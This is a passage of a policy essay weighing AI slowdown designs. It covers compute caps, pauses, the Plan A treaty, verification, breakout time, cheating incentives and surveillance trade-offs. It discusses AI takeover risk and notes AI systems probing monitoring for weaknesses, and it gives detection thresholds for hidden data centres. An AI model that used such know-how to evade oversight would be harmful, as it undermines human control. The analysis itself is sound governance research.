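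Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) goes further and finds that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Their scores differed by 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a small difference in score can take months to close, and public tests seem to understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. These comparisons also leave out models that American companies use only internally.

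Chinese companies seem to be three to ten months behind, and Scher and colleagues' six months is still a fair central estimate. But the lead might last longer than its present size suggests. Lifland and colleagues put the raw lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy. They add that American companies could not currently protect their models from a determined state. If American companies slowed down and improved their security, they might end up with a larger lead than if they raced and had their best models stolen.

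### How soon better methods make up for fewer chips

A rival with far fewer chips can also catch up with a leader that has stopped, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed to match it. If that requirement halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival with 10% of the leader's compute has to wait about 27 months for the requirement to fall tenfold (3.3 halvings). A rival with 1% has to wait about 53 months (6.6 halvings).

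How much time the softer measures gain depends heavily on how fast methods improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the length of tasks a model can complete rises with training compute in the same way in both. From this pattern it estimates that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, a little faster than Ho and colleagues' central figure. The highest rate Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, would leave very little time.

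| Estimated rate of algorithmic progress | Rival with 10% of the compute catches up in | Rival with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months (Ho and colleagues, slow end) | 47 months | 93 months |
| Halving every 8 months (Ho and colleagues, central) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 3.5-fold a year (time-horizon paper) | 22 months | 44 months |
| Halving every 5 months (Ho and colleagues, fast end) | 17 months | 33 months |
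| Sixtyfold a year (highest rate Barnett cites) | 7 months | 13 months |

Carlsmith notes that automated research could also make progress faster than it has been so far. If methods improved three times as fast as Ho and colleagues' central rate, the rival with 10% would need only nine months, and the rival with 1% would need eighteen.

These calculations hold the rival's compute constant. If the rival also doubled its stock of chips every year, it would need 16 months instead of 27. If a pause slowed research enough to double the halving time to 16 months, a rival with 10% of the compute and no new chips would need 53 months. A secret project also has to find or steal the new methods, and companies like OpenAI no longer publish most of theirs.

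Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, especially if it tightened the limits as methods improved. But he regards algorithmic progress as a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades.

Pacing preserves a lead for longer than a halt does, because the leader keeps improving. If it improves at half its rival's speed, the rival with 10% of the compute needs 53 months to catch up, twice as long as if the leader had stopped.

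### When hidden data centres become too small to find

Better methods also let a secret project fit into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of compute at which a policy stops working. For example, an agreement might detect any violation that needs 100,000 chips but miss almost all that need 1,000.

They find that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones get more expensive as the dangerous amount of compute falls, but do not suddenly fail. Inspectors watch each known chip anyway, and new chips come from a handful of factories. The search for hidden chips fails before either of these. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre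 container. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the 10,000-chip level, but missed all four smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

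This gives a rough estimate of how long any agreement that controls only chips would stay effective. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, it would need 10,000 after 27 months, which is about the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect, and 1,000 after 53 months. If the number of chips needed fell sixtyfold a year, it would reach those levels after 7 and 13 months.

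A one-year soft measure could end before reaching the breaking point, at least at the central rate. But the requirement would keep falling during that year, so a government that only waited would find a halt harder to enforce afterward. The year is much more useful if officials spend it finding and registering chips while those chips still need large buildings.

### A year near the danger is worth more than a year now

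How much a delay improves safety depends on whether it falls in Calero's critical window, the period just before models reach a dangerous ability. During this window, researchers can test models that show early forms of the problem and use them to speed up their own safety work.

Suppose the window would last six months at normal speed. A six-month ban that ended before the window opened would leave it six months long. Halving the speed of progress throughout the window would extend it to twelve months. Both measures delay the dangerous system by six months, but only the slowdown gives researchers more time with the models they most need to study.

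Nobody can see exactly where the window begins or ends, so Calero prefers limits that officials can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives (*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*). Staying in the window can also do harm if nobody uses the time well, because it gives thieves longer to steal the models and other developers longer to reproduce them. Once researchers have learned most of what they can from those models, they need more capable ones to learn much more. Calero still sees a case for a complete pause if the harm would come suddenly, if there are no good warning signs, if researchers would learn little more from models close to the danger than from earlier ones, or if preparation would take more time than a slowdown could provide.

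Lifland and colleagues find that a constant research cap gains most of its time at fairly low levels of capability, but that time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when progress is most dangerous and AI systems can help most with safety. The year that Dean and Larsen hope for might therefore be worth less than a later year. A deployment lag gains more of its time late, and a limit on assessed risk could in principle put the delay where it reduces risk most.

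Lifland and colleagues are confident that AI companies should slow down sharply by the time those companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The group's median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether a sharp slowdown today would be clearly good or roughly neutral, but all favour testing a moderate one now so that auditors and officials learn how to run a stricter slowdown.

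### The rebound after a slowdown

An overhang can cancel some of the delay from a slowdown, because progress then runs faster than normal until developers have used up the overhang. The AI Futures Project's relation between compute and speed suggests that if compute doubles during a one-year slowdown, an intelligence explosion that starts afterwards runs about 1.6 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken twelve months then takes a little over seven. It ends about seven months later than it would have without the slowdown, instead of a year later, and the world has less time to react while it is happening.

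Longer slowdowns can create far larger overhangs. Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 while companies kept adding chips. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The intelligence explosion would run 25 times as fast as it would have in 2030 if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040. The growing stock of chips would also give each party a stronger reason to break the agreement.

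How much the rebound matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a slowdown. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10% and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, a large overhang could cause one. The rebound is therefore a stronger objection for people who think the danger is moderate, and they are also the most likely to prefer soft measures.

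Forethought leans towards the opposite design, which would hold back growth in the number of chips and let software improve slowly, because it is easy to add chips later and very hard to persuade anyone to destroy them. But new software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and small, efficient models may reason in ways that people cannot read.

Other arguments suggest a weaker rebound. Calero points out that chipmakers improve partly through practice and large orders, so a slowdown of several years would reduce demand and slow their progress too. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a full catch-up is unrealistic because a pause would interrupt the process in which impressive new systems attract researchers, who then speed up the field. But it leaves open how much worse two years of progress in one jump would be than the same progress spread over two years.

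### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom and Carlsmith both compare the safety gained by waiting with the harm that happens in the meantime. Bostrom counts only people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence immediately or never, launching would lengthen their lives on average if the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

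The result changes when waiting makes a launch safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the best wait then depends on how the yearly death rate compares with the yearly fall in the risk from AI. The wait is short when safety research is either very slow or very fast. Suppose the starting risk is 20%. If a year of safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk, people alive today do best with an immediate launch, because too many would die while waiting for a small improvement. The best wait is about eight months if a year of work removes 10% of the remaining risk, and about 31 months if it removes half. If it removes 90%, the best wait is 15 months, because almost all the risk is gone by then.

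In many of the settings Bostrom tries in his model, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before using it fully. For a good part of this range, the best delay is about a year. More pessimistic assumptions lead to a long pause. If the starting risk is 80% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is almost 14 years.

Carlsmith applies a similar test to humanity as a whole, assuming a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, which would add up to about 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence removed that risk, another year of delay would be worth it as long as it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who cares about the deaths of people now alive would instead use their yearly death rate, about 0.75%, as the threshold. Carlsmith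 thinks several years of delay would easily meet either standard.

Lifland and colleagues give an example of what the US might achieve by slowing down while staying ahead of China. In their example, a full-speed intelligence explosion carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and limiting the risk that companies are allowed to take lowers this to about 40%. They chose the numbers for illustration and are highly uncertain about them. They estimate that slowing down without China could gain at most a year or so, and a fall of 35 percentage points in that time would be 350 times Carlsmith's minimum for humanity as a whole. If the true benefit were only a hundredth as large, it would still exceed that minimum, though not the higher one for people now alive.

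The test is much harder for a halt that lasts decades. At 0.1% a year, the background risk over 30 years is about 3 percentage points, and the halt has to reduce AI risk by more than that, even ignoring the dangers of enforcing it. The background risk could also rise during a slowdown, for instance if existing AI makes engineered pandemics easier. Carlsmith therefore warns against demanding something close to proof of safety before development resumes. The first years of a delay are probably the most valuable, because researchers solve the easier problems first.

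Supporters of a halt could reply that solving only the easier problems saves nobody. The test favors neither view because its only input is how much each year of delay reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

### A worked comparison

To compare designs, we need to know how much risk each one removes, how much it adds through enforcement, and how likely it is to be adopted. As an invented example, suppose that an enforced halt removes 10 percentage points of catastrophic risk and adds 4 through war or tyranny, while a soft measure removes 3 and adds 0.5. If both were certain to be adopted, the halt would be better, because it would reduce risk by a net 6 points, compared with 2.5 for the soft measure.

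Now suppose governments have a 10% chance of adopting the halt and a 40% chance of adopting the soft measure. The expected benefit of campaigning for the halt is 10% of 6, or 0.6 points. For the soft measure, it is 40% of 2.5, or 1.0 points. The soft measure now has the higher expected benefit, but a fairly small change in most of the numbers would reverse the result.

| Number | Value in the example | Value at which the two designs tie |
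|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments adopt the halt | 10% | 17% |
| Chance of adopting the soft measure | 40% | 24% |
| Risk the halt removes | 10 points | 14 points |
| Risk the halt adds | 4 points | 0 points |
| Risk the soft measure removes | 3 points | 2 points |
| Risk the soft measure adds | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

Each row changes one number and keeps the others fixed. Even if enforcement did no harm at all, the halt would only match the softer measures, because its main weakness in this example is that governments probably won't adopt it. A modest rise in political support, from 10% to 17%, would have the same effect.

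Someone who accepts MIRI's premises would use very different numbers. If the halt removed 60 points of risk and the soft measure removed 5, the halt would still come out ahead, 5.6 points to 1.8, even if it had only a 10% chance of adoption. If soft measures removed no risk, campaigning for one would be slightly harmful. The result therefore depends mostly on how dangerous AI is and how much a short delay helps, and less on the exact size of the enforcement hazards.

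Campaigners can also pursue both. If the two efforts do not interfere, the halt still contributes 0.6 points. The soft measure's 40% chance in the 90% of cases where governments reject the halt adds another 0.9, for a total of 1.5. Pursuing both is better than pursuing the soft measure alone unless the campaign for a halt drives away so many potential supporters that the soft measure's chance falls from 40% to below about 18%.

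## Whether softer measures survive cheating and refusal

A cap or a pause delays AI only if the companies and governments that matter keep to it. Some may cheat, and others may never join. MIRI's draft agreement plans for this with responses that escalate from questions to air strikes. A soft measure only postpones the threat of force until somebody defects, unless nobody important would want to break the agreement or the other parties could cope with a breach without using force. Supporters of soft measures have to show that one of these conditions holds.

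### When each side would rather wait

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In that situation, neither side can rely on the other's promise unless the other would lose something by breaking it.

Carlsmith thinks the race may be easier to stop than that, and gives an example with two countries. If a country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise that country leads the world. If its rival gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise the country ends up better off than if its rival led, but worse off than if it led itself. A government that expects its rival to race should race too, because winning is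 safer than losing and leads to a world it prefers. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may outweigh the benefit of leading the world.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, while either can catch a hare alone, so waiting for the stag makes sense only if the other hunter waits too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends largely on what each side expects the other to do.

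Carlsmith's risks produce a stag hunt only if governments don't value dominance too highly. Suppose a government gives a score of 100 to a world it leads, 75 to a shared world, 50 to a world its rival leads and 0 to extinction. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. The government's average scores are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
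| Government races | 50 | 35 |

With these scores, the government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Inspections might provide that much confidence without any threat. But if the government scored the shared world below about 56, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

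Past arms races may be a poor guide here because a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would kill its owner too, as MIRI's Scher pointed out in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* But Carlsmith accepts that a government that thinks the risk is imaginary may race anyway, and may not even want a slowdown that binds everyone. Other governments could then only try to persuade it, offer it something else or pressure it.

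### How long monitoring can deter cheating

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes the less hopeful case, a prisoner's dilemma, and asks how long a pause could still last. In Gan's example, for 36 months, two countries stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. One starts six months ahead. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country, if it finds out in time, restarts its own development. Since this penalty involves no attack, the model is a useful test of whether a pause can hold without force.

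Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time and 1.0 if its rival does. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance that the rival responds in time reaches about 32%. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than that.

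That condition gets harder to meet as the pause goes on. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader, whose progress has stopped. This is in line with Lifland and colleagues' estimate for China. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A secret project that starts a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The later a project starts, the less time inspectors have to find it, so they have to search more intensively, which costs more.

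With the most monitoring both countries would pay for, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of finding a secret project. Catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries.

| Single change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
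| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause cannot start |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer, and therefore more valuable to both sides. The model's upper limit is 31.8 months, because beyond that the planned restart at month 36 would come before a cheater could catch up.

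Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The general result is more reliable. If chips accumulate during a pause, each side has less and less time to respond to a breakout, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

How tempted a government is to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks its own secret project would be. Gan assumes that a lone cheater runs a 20% risk of catastrophe, compared with 10% if both countries comply. By Gan's formula, if the cheater's risk were above 34%, a government would do better to comply than to cheat, even if nobody found out. At the 50% in Carlsmith's example, there would be no temptation to cheat. Convincing both governments that the danger is real could therefore do more to sustain a pause than better inspections.

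Deterring a rational government is also much easier than making cheating impossible. With just enough monitoring to deter a breakout, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring. This would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating, so neither would agree to pay for it. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a single successful breakout would kill everyone.

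A rival may also have no reason to believe the threat to restart. Gan models a case with much higher risks, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, and its rival knows this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

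### If a rival never joins

Gan also considers a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under several policies.

| Leader's policy | If the danger ends when one country finishes | If it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Use 5% of compute for capabilities research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
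| Deployment lag | 87% | 97% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The risk levels depend on pessimistic assumptions, partly borrowed from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the ranking of the measures matters more than the percentages. A cap on research compute helps even though the rival refuses to join. The cap matches the minimum shares that Lifland and colleagues suggested, with 70% of compute for customers. A deployment lag and a risk limit do worse than racing if the danger ends when one country finishes. Both slow the leader mostly in the last stages, when AI is most dangerous, so a less careful rival can catch up then. Lifland and Dean judged a cap and a lag to be about equally good, but the cap does better in Gan's results if China does not take part.

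The leader can respond to refusal without attacking or threatening anyone, by better protecting its methods from its rival. In the model, if this halves the rate at which the rival learns from those methods, the leader can pause for about 15 months instead of 12 before losing its lead. If the danger ends when one country finishes, the chance of catastrophe then falls from 29% to 18%. Chip restrictions that halved the growth of the rival's research capacity would add less than half as much time. Better security is therefore one of the few measures that make a slowdown both safer and less dependent on other countries' consent.

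### Keeping a minimum breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran addressed the danger of cheating by controlling "breakout time", the time a violator would need to reach the forbidden result. It limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that making enough material for a bomb would take at least a year. That would give inspectors time to notice a violation and governments time to respond.

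Governments could design an AI pause the same way, stopping development early enough that a skilled team with plenty of chips would still need two or three years to build a dangerous system. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that an intended three years might turn out to be one, but even a year would give governments a chance to act.

The parties to a slowdown could control breakout time by limiting how capable the permitted models are or how many chips one owner may hold. They would tighten either limit if somebody published a better training method. Keeping the number of chips constant would also help with the problem in Gan's model, where the time to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing.

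A capable AI model helps to build the next one, whereas a country with half the uranium it needs for a bomb has to work just as hard for the other half. A limit set just below the dangerous level of capability therefore leaves much less time than it seems to. If today's best models could help a team reach full recursive self-improvement within a year or two, governments that wanted a three-year breakout time would have to delete some of them or drastically reduce the number of chips. Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, or recall the open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best ones. Breakout time would have been a more practical basis for an agreement a few years ago.

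### Plan A arranges the punishment in advance

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A, the most detailed attempt to make a slowdown safe against cheating. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, declare their chips and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Development then continues at a controlled pace, with AI companies publishing all their research, until AI systems match the best human experts in about 2035. A second pause of about five years follows.

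Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the deal as "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

A collapse of the deal is a harder problem, because the countries keep building data centres throughout and would resume the race with far more computing power than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants a breakdown to return everyone roughly to where they started. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how his plan would make each country's new chips easy for its rival to destroy or switch off. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own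 in Canada, so that each could reach the other's. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival.

In the scenario quoted by *A short summary of AI 2040*, if the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China would destroy its machines to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

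This should be less likely to start a war than a missile strike on Chinese or American soil, and both governments would have agreed to it beforehand. But Plan A stops being a soft measure once someone breaks it. By joining, each government gives its greatest rival the means to cripple much of its economy.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic doubts that governments would accept such a dangerous arrangement without rules for disagreements, and suspects that any rule acceptable to one country would be unacceptable to the other.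 Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that the plan would improve on the present situation even without one. That may be true, but a government will want to know how disputes will be settled before it puts its economy at risk.

The host countries could also cause trouble. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes the plan for treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. They would bargain for money, technology and security guarantees, as would the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment.

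### Would China agree?

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project thinks China would have good reason to join, because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. The LessWrong critic is less sure, because China already leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not believe that a lag of several months in AI would cause their country's downfall. Kokotajlo answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

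Diplomacy has not come close to testing these arguments. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in late September 2026, but no public US–Chinese agreement to slow AI development seems to have resulted from that autumn's talks. Neither country signed the Paris Call in November.

Like Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, so that it can restrain them without waiting for a treaty. Plan A gives only a 5–20% chance that it or something like it will happen, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be roughly 15% if it did.

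### The dry tinder objection

Forethought compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. The tinder is mainly the chip overhang. An intelligence explosion in 2033 would run 25 times as fast as one in 2030, because there would be about 100 times as much computing power.

Unused methods would accumulate along with the chips. Under Plan A, researchers publish their ideas and governments decide which are too dangerous to use, so a defector could start with a collection of banned techniques. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, and any that suspected a rival was about to start would be tempted to start first.

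The victims of a breakout would therefore have to detect it and destroy the cheater's chips quickly, since a delay of several days might be fatal. Even a quick response could come too late if the cheater had already copied its new model to another site. Forethought doubts that inspectors could be fast and reliable enough against an opponent with millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weaknesses in the monitoring.

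Its greatest doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it protects the cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race.

Destruction could also leave China further behind. In the scenario's figures for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States. Once both had lost their new data centres, they would have only the chips stored since before the deal, and China would have a tenth as many of these as the United States. To stop the cheater from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot-run economy, and would lose its own in return. Forethought points out that Nvidia got the US government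 to remove export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destroying most of the economy to be vastly greater.

The deal would therefore depend on both governments staying convinced, through changes of leadership, that a fast intelligence explosion would be worse than losing most of their industry. Forethought suggests having reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would prevent hesitation but also remove the last chance to correct a false alarm.

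False alarms are a particular danger because nobody knows what clear evidence of a breakout would look like. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it can, but the LessWrong critic expects warning of an AI breakout to come from a panel of experts who often disagree. A government might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to a breakout, such as because its economy depended less on AI than its rival's.

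These objections apply mainly to a plan that keeps adding chips. The AI Futures Project's Thomas Larsen concludes that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. If either is unreliable, it is safer to limit the number of chips, as Forethought prefers, than to rely on governments to destroy them later.

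### Sabotage without an agreement

Rivals could also deter each other without a treaty. Carlsmith discusses a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might quietly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, attack a data centre with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already roughly in this position.

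The threat of sabotage is more believable than Plan A's threat because the saboteur does not have to give up its own data centres. It also needs no inspectors or agreed limits. But the target has not consented to it and may retaliate. Carlsmith sees some value in a deterrent that arises from existing rivalries, but considers it dangerously unstable because it works only while countries cannot defend their projects against sabotage. Each side has a reason to hide and fortify its data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

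Research on verification offers little guidance on how to respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten state that their survey stops once inspectors detect a violation, and does not examine what response would follow or what would make it an effective deterrent. The three arrangements discussed here differ in how they respond to violations.

| Arrangement | Response to cheating | Cost to the country that responds |
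|---|---|---|
| Gan's pause | Restart development | It takes part in a dangerous race |
| Plan A | Destroy the cheater's data centres | It loses its own data centres |
| Mutual sabotage | Damage the cheater's project | It risks retaliation and war |

Cheating on a modest soft measure calls for a much weaker response. If a research cap delays each participant by a few months, a cheater gains a few months on the others, who can then drop their own caps. They lose the remaining benefit of the slowdown but have little reason to start a war. As limits get stricter and last longer, a successful cheater gains a larger advantage, and a government that has promised never to use force will find that promise harder to keep.

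### Does an effective slowdown lead to mass surveillance?

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that researches internet policy, answered Anthropic's June call for a pause option by arguing that no slowdown can be both effective and mild. It thinks that governments could not force a pause on a large and powerful country, and that an effective pause would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide." It also does not expect better verification to help much. The group had tried to promote a neutral body that would identify the sources of cyberattacks, and it concluded from those attempts that designing an institution is much easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

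The argument is strong against a halt that lasts for decades. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, the price would fall back to its old level within seven to ten years at that rate. Better training methods would make dangerous models even cheaper to train, until enforcers had to watch universities and eventually private homes. Astral Codex Ten accepts that a deal like Plan A becomes impossible once ordinary academic computers can train a dangerous model.

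Bostrom's worry that a short pause could become permanent has a precedent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month suspension of some nuclear power plants, which became part of its permanent exit from nuclear power. Biologists, however, lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. An AI pause might be harder to lift, because people who want to protect their jobs may support keeping it, along with those who fear a catastrophe.

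The argument is much weaker against a slowdown of a year or two. Almost all the relevant chips are still in large buildings, so inspectors would not need to watch the general public. The danger is that a government sets up a limited system and then extends it each time even smaller projects become dangerous.

Plan A's monitoring already extends beyond the data centres themselves. According to the LessWrong critic, it would let governments monitor most of the work AI systems do by tapping the data centres' optical cables. Companies could use up to 100,000 H100-equivalent chips worldwide to serve customers without keeping any record. The limit for work without that privacy is 100 billion chips, a million times as many. If most of the economy runs on AI, officials could read most of what people write, plan and buy. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work with much more private use, and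 that he expects surveillance to be worse under most of the alternatives. A commenter responded that the governments running such a system would always prefer the version without privacy and could jointly choose it.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making it transparent and including expiry clauses. Plan A divides oversight to some extent, because each country regulates its own companies and there is no global regulator. Divided oversight works best when the bodies have different interests, since two governments that both want to read their citizens' messages would not restrain each other.

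Expiry dates could make cheating less attractive as well as guarding against a permanent ban, because a secret project may not have time to catch up if development will restart soon. Gan's figures imply that a pause of about 25 months, instead of 36, might hold until its planned end. Up to month 18.9, monitoring that both countries would pay for is enough to deter a breakout, and a project that began later could not overtake the leader before the restart. A late project could still narrow the leader's advantage, which Gan's simple payoffs leave out. Both countries must also believe the date, because a late breakout becomes tempting again if either expects an extension.
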